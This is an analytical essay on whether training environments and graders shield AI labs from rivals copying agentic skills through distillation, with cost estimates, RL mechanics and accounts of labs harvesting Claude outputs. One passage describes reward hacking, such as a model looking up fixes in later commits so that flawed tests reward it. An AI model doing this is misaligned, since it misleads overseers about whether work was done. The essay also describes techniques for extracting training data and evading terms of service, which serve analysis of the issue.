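# Training environments and graders as a barrier to copying agentic capabilities

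## How an agentic skill is trained and what its outputs reveal

An agentic capability is an AI model's skill at completing a task through many steps of acting, observing the result and adjusting, usually with software tools. Fixing a bug in a large codebase and filing an expense report in office software both require it. Large language models first learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, then acquire much of their agentic skill through practice. The developer gives the model tasks in an environment, which is a software setting with files, tools and services, and rules for how the model's actions change them. Each task has a starting state, an instruction and a grader, which is a program, a test suite or a second model that scores the attempt. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

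Customers of the finished model get its outputs but not the environments and graders used to train it. A competitor can buy those outputs from the model (the teacher) and train another model (the student) on them, which is called distillation. Distillation worked very well for mathematical reasoning, where the written solutions contained most of what a student needed. Agentic skills may be harder to distill because so much of what produces them stays inside the laboratory. If so, a stock of good environments could keep a leading laboratory ahead for a long time.

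### The cheap copies of early 2025

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, became known for reasoning at length before answering. Interconnects' *RL backlog*, a newsletter post on the reasoning models that followed, estimates that OpenAI spent about 18 months getting the initial data to train it. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the researchers gave a base model questions with known answers and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

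Copying such a skill took far fewer resources. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and a solution for each. They kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given examples, to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the cost as a few tens of dollars.

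The student's score on the same AIME rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, with the help of a technique that makes the model think longer when it tries to stop. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem test. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions used for training were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, which it evidently did. DeepSeek used more data to copy its own model. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 800,000 examples reached 72.6%, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

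Qwen already solved about a quarter of the AIME problems before training on the examples, so they may have drawn out existing ability more than they added any. DeepSeek also reported that a distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat one of the same size trained by RL alone. Interconnects argues that this apparently strong evidence for copying over practice rests on an unfair comparison, because the distilled model should be compared with a model of that size put through DeepSeek's whole recipe, which would probably have won.

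### The copying ratio

To compare mathematics with agentic work it helps to have one quantity. Call the copying ratio the cost of matching a skill with access to the leader's outputs, divided by the cost of first developing it:

R = C_copy / C_first

A ratio near 0 means the outputs give a copier nearly everything it needs, while a ratio near 1 means they save it almost nothing. The ratio is meaningful only for a specified skill level on a specified test, since the last few points of performance may cost more than all the rest.

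For s1, the ratio of copying cost to development cost is clearly tiny, although nobody outside Google can calculate it because Google's development cost is not public. The seven GPU-hours also understate the cost of copying, because they leave out some 59,000 calls to the teacher, the filtering with three other models, and the researchers' time. The filtering mattered, because AIME scores fell by around 30% on average when Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random or took the longest ones.

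*Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, lists such hidden costs. Someone copying a model must pay for the teacher's outputs or, if the teacher is open-weight, for the servers to run it. Some forms of distillation, in which the teacher responds to the student's own attempts during training, need constant access to the teacher's parameters, so they can't use closed models as teachers. Using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher requires at least one extra server.

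That model's developers used RL instead, with no teacher in the training run, and spent 13,109 GPU-hours, or about $26,000. So the low cost of catching up does not prove that the leader's outputs made it possible, because developing the skill independently also gets cheaper once a method is public. To estimate fairly how much outputs help, one would compare two latecomers with the same base model and the same published methods, only one of which has the outputs. Even that comparison is hard to control, because the base model may already have been trained on such outputs. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the ordinary web pages in its pretraining data.

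### One bug fix, from instruction to weight update

Django is a widely used framework for building websites in Python. Its login function used to query the database even when nobody had supplied a username. A developer fixed this with two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. Making this repair is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark built from repairs to open-source Python projects. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, describe training tasks in the same format. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on this task.

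The laboratory first copies the repository as it stood at the commit before the repair. It installs the code and its dependencies in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where a mistaken command can do no harm. It then gives the model the text of the original bug report as the instruction, along with its own guidance. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's description of how it runs the benchmark, the prompt also covers the available tools and the token budget, and includes an instruction not to change the existing tests.

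The model then makes many attempts, each in a fresh copy of the sandbox. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the record of the model's actions, the environment's responses and any visible reasoning is called a trajectory. In one rollout the model might search for the login function, read the file, reproduce the fault with a short script and then edit the right lines. In another it might edit the wrong file and stop.

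According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the grader uses two sets of tests for each problem. One set fails on the old code and passes if the repair is correct. The other passes both before and after a correct repair, so it detects damage to the rest of the program. The model can't see either set while it works. It passes only if every test passes, so in training the reward would be 1 or 0.

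The last step turns rewards into a change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rollouts of one task with each other. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If two of 16 attempts at the Django repair pass, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Each passing rollout then has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failing one about −0.38. The update makes the outputs in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A cap limits how much the algorithm gains from any one change, and a penalty holds the model near an earlier version of itself.

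If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attempts use computing time but provide no information about which actions were better.

Grading takes more work in software engineering than in mathematics. DeepSeek could check a mathematical answer with a fixed rule because the model had to write it in a set place, such as a box. To grade code, a laboratory has to run a test suite in the right version of the right software. *DeepSeek-R1* gives long evaluation times as the reason DeepSeek had not applied RL to software engineering at scale, and reports no huge improvement over the model's predecessor in that area.

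### The cold start

Since equal scores teach nothing, RL needs at least one success to begin. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of one or more successes in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 64 rollouts and a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73%. With a success rate of 0.01%, it is about 0.6%, and a laboratory would need about 6,900 rollouts for an even chance of one success. Smaller groups yield a usable signal less often. At DeepSeek's group size of 16, a task with a 2% success rate gives one only about 28% of the time.

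This is the cold start problem. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) states that GRPO and its predecessor, PPO, make no progress when the initial model almost never produces rewarded behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise ties the success of RL to whether the base model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour. For this reason, several practitioners who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted to buy tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested including some tasks with a 0% solve rate, since the model can become able to solve them after training on the easier ones. The model may have little left to learn from a task it solves around 70% of the time, and the laboratory might drop it.

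One way around this problem is to use a grader that gives partial credit, for instance for each test passed, which can rank attempts that all fail outright. Another is to fine-tune the model on successful trajectories first, as the open project OpenThoughts-Agent has tried on agentic tasks. If this raises the success rate from 0.01% to 2%, the chance of a usable signal in 64 rollouts goes from 0.6% to 73%.

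The arithmetic suggests that a leader's outputs are worth most to a latecomer with good environments but a model too weak to learn from them. A modest number of the leader's successful trajectories could enable that model to start learning. They are also useful to a latecomer with no working RL system, since fine-tuning can use a single good trajectory, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ in score. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

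### What a customer receives

A customer who rents the finished model and uses it on their own repository sees each command it runs, each file it opens and each edit it makes, and also gets the final patch. The seller can hardly hide these actions when the tools run on the customer's machine, because the machine has to receive a command to execute it.

Reasoning is easier to withhold. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users from the start and, as Interconnects recounts, banned people who tried to extract them. Anthropic began restricting access later. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. According to Anthropic's current documentation, customers never receive the raw chain of thought, only a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. The reasoning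 itself is passed back and forth in encrypted blocks so that the model can continue from it in the next turn. The s1 recipe depended on a teacher model whose reasoning anyone could collect through a paid interface, so a copier can no longer follow it as written with these models.

Four parts of the training stay out of the customer's sight entirely.

- The distribution of tasks: which kinds of work the laboratory chose, in what proportions, at what difficulty and in what order.
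- The graders, including the hidden tests and whatever the laboratory did to stop models from cheating them.
- The failed rollouts. A customer can watch the finished model fail, but does not get 16 scored attempts from one identical starting state, which is what the advantage formula needs.
- The infrastructure that starts the sandboxes, keeps them alive through long rollouts and returns the scores.

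A customer may have the harness, the software around a model that provides the tools, memory, permissions, checks and execution loop it needs to work through a long task. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the model's own abilities. Part of an agent's performance comes from the harness. A student model that imitates trajectories recorded in one harness may do worse in another, so a copier has reason to reproduce the harness as well.

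### Whether environments leave traces in outputs

The argument so far assumes that the environments stay hidden because nobody shares them. But training in those environments shapes a model, so the model's outputs might reveal something about them.

A grader sometimes leaves a visible mark on a model's outputs. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the rise to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but also favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin", and the habit then spread to responses without it. Users had noticed the odd language, but they could not have written down the grader from that alone. Finding the cause took material that only OpenAI had. Its staff compared outputs from RL runs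 with and without the creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards more systematically, by looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the reward from the outputs. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, and new models trained with them got similar or better results on toxicity tests. Outputs can therefore reveal something about the reward, but the result is narrow. The models had only 70 million and 410 million parameters, and the method compared their outputs with those of the same models before the training, which nobody outside a closed laboratory can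 usually obtain. Many different reward functions also fit the same behaviour, so the data cannot single out the true one. Toxicity can be judged from the text alone, but whether a patch works depends on a repository in a particular state, so a score for how plausible the patch looks is a poor substitute for running it.

A model's outputs reveal its training tasks more readily than its rewards. The strongest evidence comes from *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Chat models learn late in training to recognise special markers that open a user's turn. Given only these markers, a model tended to produce a user's question and then an answer, much like the examples from that stage of training.

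They first tried this on OLMo 2, because its developers have published all its training data. They drew a million samples from the model and compared them with the training data by meaning. Comparing exact wording would have missed at least nine tenths of the matches, since even a changed number or a reordered list of options prevents an exact match. They then trained a fresh base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It came close to the original model on most of eight benchmarks and did better on a few. It scored clearly lower on following precise instructions (50% against 66%) and somewhat lower on a set of competition mathematics problems (17% against 21%).

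The result for RL is more surprising, because RL only rewards good attempts, whereas SFT explicitly teaches a model to reproduce its examples. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by RL on public mathematics questions, reproduced some of those questions word for word. The probability of the model producing some of them rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before RL to 10⁻⁵ after it. Barbero and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They also extracted a whole RL dataset from a model they had trained, used Gemini to filter out the faulty items, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model recovered most of the original's performance on four mathematics benchmarks.

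The experiment effectively recovered the graders for mathematics, because such a grader consists of a reference answer and a rule for comparing answers, and the model writes out a correct answer along with the question. The experiment provides no comparable evidence for agentic tasks, since neither model had trained in an environment with tools or hidden tests. Hidden tests would probably be harder to recover. The model could memorise the mathematics questions because they were part of the text it processed in training, but it receives only the result of a hidden test, a 1 or a 0, and cannot recite a file that was never in its input. Bug reports and the code around them do pass through the model, so those could leak.

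The attack is also limited in practice because it requires control over the markers, which users of open-weight models have but users of closed models normally do not. Barbero and colleagues think there may be a way around this, but they did not test one.

Closed models do reveal some memorised material in other ways. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models of the time about SWE-bench Verified problems, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair to the Django login function from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, recited both the description and the repair. RL may make this kind of recall easier. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that RL on harmless facts makes it easier to extract private data that a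 model has already memorised, such as email addresses. But the Django repair had been on the public internet for years. OpenAI's test shows that closed models can recite public tasks, but not whether they would recite private ones. The recitations it published are of descriptions and repairs, not hidden tests.

A copier could write new graders, based partly on the regression tests that coding agents often write as they work and that customers can keep. These tests share the blind spots of the model that wrote them, so if it misreads a bug report, its fix and its test will be wrong in the same way.

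Even experts with full access find good tests hard to write. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to faults it did not describe. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. In training, tests that pass solutions they should reject are at least as dangerous. For example, a model may look up the fix in later commits left in the repository, and the grader will reward it. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the quality they cared about most. Achieving that resistance takes many rounds of testing.

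### The four things a copier must obtain

The cost of copying an agentic skill, the top half of the copying ratio, is the cost of the student's own training plus that of four inputs:

- Trajectories. Anyone with an account can buy them from the leader, usually without the full reasoning.
- Tasks. A copier needs some merely to have something to ask the leader's model. Public repositories supply many, and laboratories pay specialist firms hundreds or thousands of dollars apiece for others.
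- Graders. The leader's own are the input for which there is the least evidence of leakage, so a copier has to buy or build them.
- Infrastructure. The copier needs sandboxes and the software to run them in large numbers, and no amount of the leader's output contains either.

In mathematics, only the trajectories were scarce. Questions with known answers were free to download, the grader was a few lines of code, and no sandbox was needed.

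How many of the four an agentic copier needs depends on whether it stops at imitation or also uses RL. Supervised fine-tuning needs only trajectories and enough tasks to elicit them, while RL needs the three besides trajectories. DeepSeek's researchers say the key to unlocking reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They also found that applying RL to their distilled models brought significant further gains, which a copier misses if it stops at imitation.

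## What leading laboratories pay for environments

Laboratories buy many of their tasks and graders from outside firms, and the prices give a first idea of what a copier would have to spend. Buyers and sellers mostly keep the terms private. Barber and Denain published the fullest public account in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at environment startups, frontier laboratories and "neolabs" (newer companies that train their own models). Four others checked the findings without adding to them.

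This is closer to careful journalism than to a survey. There are only 18 interviewees, all anonymous, and many of the figures come from one person's memory. Founders of environment startups also gain if customers believe that good tasks are expensive and hard to make. The figures are most reliable where a buyer and a seller agree.

### The price list

One founder had mostly seen prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and a researcher at a neolab said this matched their own experience. A price of $20,000 is possible for an especially complex software engineering task, but rare.

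The environment around the task may cost extra. In coding it usually adds little, because preparing a repository is cheap and each environment often holds just one task. Office work needs a working replica of the software with realistic data, and one replica can serve hundreds of tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. At that price, a hundred replicas cost $2 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program. Spread over 200 tasks, the $20,000 replica adds $100 to the cost of each task and the $300,000 one adds $1,500. A laboratory can reuse a replica for later models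 without paying for it again.

Contracts often come to six or seven figures per quarter. Two founders independently said that exclusive contracts cost roughly four to five times as much. That multiple would make sense if a vendor could otherwise expect to sell the same work to four or five laboratories.

Expert labour explains a good part of these prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. The full price of a $200 task buys half an hour of a lawyer's time at that rate, and the full price of a $2,000 task buys five hours, with nothing left for engineering, checking or the vendor's margin.

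Chinese laboratories face prices of the same order. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data vendors, cites industry insiders who say that a record of a user's behaviour in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of real work that includes every operation for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These records are trajectories without graders, so the comparison with American task prices is loose. But the prices don't suggest that a Chinese copier can get its material for almost nothing.

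### Ten thousand tasks

A copier who wants 10,000 tasks for a serious RL run would pay $2 million to $20 million for them, at the usual $200 to $2,000 each. The copier would also have to pay for the computing power to train on them, which Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, puts at about $2,400 per task in an estimate quoted by Barber and Denain. That would add $24 million, more than the tasks themselves would cost at the top of the usual range.

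The $2,400 is a projection, however, and its assumptions matter. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the price of output from Grok 4, xAI's model, at $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They argued that this is what the computing is worth, since its owner could sell it to customers at that price. In their experience an attempt at a frontier task already took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Epoch AI had found such transcripts growing fivefold per year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

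500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

They assumed that a laboratory would use each task five times across its research and production runs, which gives $2,400.

Several of these inputs could be different. The group size of 64 is attributed to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16. Token prices also include the seller's margin, so a laboratory with spare chips may pay much less. However, some laboratories make 128 attempts at a hard task, which would raise the cost. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the price of the 10,000 tasks at $2 million to $20 million.

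| Assumption | Compute per task | Compute for 10,000 tasks | Tasks as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's projection | $2,400 | $24 million | 8–45% |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $480 | $4.8 million | 29–81% |
| 16 attempts per task | $600 | $6 million | 25–77% |
| Computing costs a third of the token price | $800 | $8 million | 20–71% |
| 128 attempts per task | $4,800 | $48 million | 4–29% |

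So for one training run the two costs are about the same, and which is larger depends on details that outsiders don't know. A company that trains large models can generally afford both the 10,000 tasks and the training on them.

Erdil and colleagues also used their estimate to predict that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They argued that tasks and compute are complements, so a laboratory that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task is wasting most of the compute. A bad task does waste the compute spent on it, but that doesn't mean laboratories should spend similar amounts on tasks and compute. If someone could make good tasks for $20, perhaps by automating the work, a laboratory would lose nothing by paying $20. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the prediction, because it sells expensive tasks. When Barber and Denain did their interviews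 some months later, the usual range still stopped at $2,000.

### Budgets of whole laboratories

Across a whole company, spending on compute clearly exceeds spending on environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The companies differ in size and the $19 billion covers much more than RL, but the gap is so wide that even a rough comparison supports the conclusion.

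Anthropic may also have spent far less than it discussed. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's market analysis, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would bring annual spending to only $450 million. Wing VC has invested in this market, which if anything would give it a reason to estimate high.

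The later figures from 2026 are larger but cover more than environments. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) takes these numbers from The Information's report on a financial document. They imply that model developers were paying Mercor about $1.1 billion a year. Much of that money bought evaluation and expert feedback, and Mercor did not announce its purchase of Deeptune, a startup that designs environments, until July. Compute budgets also grew. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the filing for the company's stock-market listing. Spread over ten years, the maximum would still be nearly $57 billion a year.

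At the usual prices, a billion dollars would buy somewhere between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Training on them at $2,400 each would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. By this estimate, even the biggest buyer of environments spends more on compute than on the environments, and a copier short of money would run out of compute first.

Environments could still be a large obstacle even if laboratories' budgets for them are small. An established industry can fill enormous orders for computing power, but no supplier can deliver a million good tasks within a quarter. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality, so laboratories may be spending less than they would like. The forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* relays, with scepticism, the stronger claim that past increases in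 RL used such poor environments that good ones could still bring a large jump in performance. If that is right, whoever first assembles a large stock of good tasks gains an advantage worth much more than the tasks cost.

### Why good tasks are hard to mass-produce

Office software helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees worried so much about reward hacking. A task in a copy of Excel might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region. If the grader only compares the final numbers with a reference solution, a model can type them in without building the table. But a grader that requires one particular layout will reject good work that uses another. The vendor has to run capable models on the task, see what they exploit, fix the grader and repeat the test.

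The copy of the software also introduces faults. A researcher at one laboratory complained that vendors have AI models throw together buggy websites, and that many useless environments are in circulation as a result. A model trained on a buggy copy could learn habits that fail in the real product. A subtler problem with code is that a test suite gives every patch that passes the same score, even though some are better engineered than others.

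A task's difficulty has to suit the model being trained, or every attempt gets the same score. A pass rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible. One founder's remedy is a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without help, but that expert must also be paid. Buyers also want the collection to rise smoothly in difficulty, with perhaps some tasks at a 0% pass rate, some at 5% and some at 30%. They want the tasks to share underlying skills, because a model learns less from unrelated puzzles.

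These requirements make a task's value depend on who is buying it. A weaker model may just be starting to learn from a task that the leader has dropped as too easy, while the leader's newest tasks could be useless to a follower. If the leader's model solves a task 3% of the time and the follower's model solves it 0.05% of the time, the follower has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one success in 64 attempts. A copier may therefore do better with older tasks on the market, which cost less to find and which the leader has less reason to guard.

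Someone then has to produce all this by the thousand. One founder said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. A neolab researcher said that, day to day, contractors need motivation as well as pay, and somebody has to make sure they aren't handing the job to a language model. The best task writers combine knowledge of a profession with long experience of what current models can and can't do, which is rarer than professional knowledge alone. Interviewees rated this combination above skill in machine learning.

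Buyers discover bad data late, after they have paid for it and for the training runs that expose it. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to calculate the return on their data purchases and to run ablations, which compare the results of training with and without a given set of data. Some found the data so disorganized that they blacklisted the vendor. A copier new to the market will probably bear some of these costs too, and no price per task includes them.

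### What stays private

Laboratories do not share the environments they build themselves. One founder described to Barber and Denain "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories expand their own data teams. An in-house team saves the laboratory the vendor's margin and keeps its training goals private. In some fields, such as AI research, the laboratory's own staff are also the best experts available. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building such a team to rely less on outside suppliers, and that xAI took a similar approach from the start.

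Some of the best raw material for environments is not on the market, so a copier can't buy it from vendors. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it needs no replicas of them, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think Google has made little use of this for training so far, partly because of internal politics. Cursor can turn its users' data into tasks based on the real programming work they do in its coding tool. Other laboratories have partnered with software companies, as Anthropic has with Benchling for work in biology, and Barber and Denain think the partners probably help create environments. A copier can imitate the software from outside, although Google has made that harder by limiting how fast others can scrape its products.

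Exclusive contracts give a laboratory limited protection because they cover the environments, while the vendor's engineers keep what they have learned and can use it on the next customer's order. Kourabi and Patel say that most environment startups sell under such contracts, and that Anthropic is often a young vendor's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. They also believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors because it wants environments to become a cheap commodity. If that works, environments will become cheap for its rivals too.

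### How environments spread

The vendors have good reason to look for more customers. At the start of 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Investors have kept funding such companies since then. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, some of it from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). A few developers give environments away.

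Large suppliers already serve both leading laboratories and their followers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the biggest, sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments played a huge part in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they publish no contract or experiment to support this. Mercor's intentions are better documented. The company plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as clients, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, where he wrote that developers of open models are now adopting what Mercor built for the frontier laboratories, and that all its customers draw on the same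 experts and evaluation methods. His claim is promotional, but the arrangement he describes would spread know-how between laboratories without anyone copying a file.

After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several laboratories largely stopped using the company because they did not want Meta to learn which data they were asking for. Scale had been one of the leading laboratories' largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Some of its staff moved to Meta's superintelligence group, and the laboratories could not remove what those people already knew by cancelling contracts.

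A vendor can also lose data to thieves. In spring 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies hit by the attack, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors at work. Reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects remained unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These accounts contain no evidence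 that a competitor obtained a usable environment, but Meta evidently thought the exposure serious. It had still not resumed the work in late July, according to 茄子.

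## Anthropic's report that rivals collected Claude's agentic outputs

A competitor can benefit from a leader's training by querying the finished model, even without a vendor's stolen files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of the company's terms of service. The last column of the table converts the counts into trajectories, assuming one exchange is one turn and a trajectory has 50 turns.

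| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Equivalent in trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to political questions | 3,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 68,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration | 260,000 |

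Anthropic does not define an exchange, so converting exchanges to trajectories gives only a rough estimate. MiniMax would have collected 1.3 million trajectories at 10 turns each, or 65,000 at 200 turns each. Some exchanges, such as DeepSeek's grading requests, were not steps in an agent's work.

Moonshot and MiniMax would still have had enough data for serious fine-tuning. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the two laboratories collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens.

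The amount of distinct text may be much smaller, because the software that runs an agent usually resends the conversation so far with every turn. If a 50-turn trajectory contains 100,000 distinct tokens, the length Mechanize reported for attempts at frontier tasks in August 2025, the two laboratories would have collected about 33 billion distinct tokens, still more than the Olmo 3 set.

MiniMax apparently wanted the newest skills in particular. Anthropic released a new model during the campaign and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

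Anthropic attributed the traffic to rivals using account and network data that outsiders cannot check, so *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, labels the counts as Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic also argued for chip export controls in its February post, so it had a reason to stress how much its rivals took.

In September Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. At 50 exchanges per trajectory, Alibaba's total would make about three million trajectories.

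However, much of this traffic may never have become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad, had three million exchanges with Claude in ten days and used most of them to clean up text it had already collected.

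### Claude as a maker of tasks and graders

Recordings of Claude at work would alone have given the rivals trajectories, but not the tasks, graders and infrastructure for RL. Anthropic describes the rivals using Claude in ways that involved all four. The table combines Anthropic's February and September accounts.

| Use of Claude | Laboratory | Input it helps to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and working with tools | Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba | Trajectories |
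| Writing out the reasoning behind a finished answer | DeepSeek | The reasoning missing from trajectories |
| Writing tasks and solutions | Zhipu | Tasks |
| Rebuilding a developer's environment from a transcript | Xiaomi | The starting states of tasks |
| Scoring answers | DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi | Graders |
| Implementing tests | Zhipu | Graders |
| Helping to develop RL environments | Alibaba | Tasks and graders |
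| Writing a distillation pipeline, launching and monitoring training runs | SenseTime | Infrastructure |

Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. This gives a copier a substitute for the reasoning that Anthropic hides, but the reconstruction may leave out the false starts and corrections in the original reasoning.

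DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics (lists of criteria). The 150,000 exchanges were too few to support a large training run. DeepSeek-R1's RL run involved about 5.3 million attempts, so even if Claude had graded a different attempt in each exchange, it would have covered less than 3% of them. But the exchanges might have been enough to train a cheaper judge, which could then score millions of attempts without Claude. Lambert similarly thinks DeepSeek probably used the samples to initialise an internal model or run a small experiment. He says so in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a later post responding to the claim that Chinese laboratories now distill during RL.

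The scores Claude assigns reflect what it can recognise as good work. They do not reveal the graders that trained Claude or any hidden tests. However, a copier does not need the leader's graders if the leader's model helps it build adequate new ones. How well environments protect a leader therefore depends partly on how well its own model can make environments for others.

In February Anthropic said that such campaigns aim either to collect responses for training or to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that RL requires. It did not give a number of tasks for any of the three laboratories. At the vendor prices that Barber and Denain collected, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. A laboratory could save a lot of money by having Claude write them, though it would still have to find the faulty ones.

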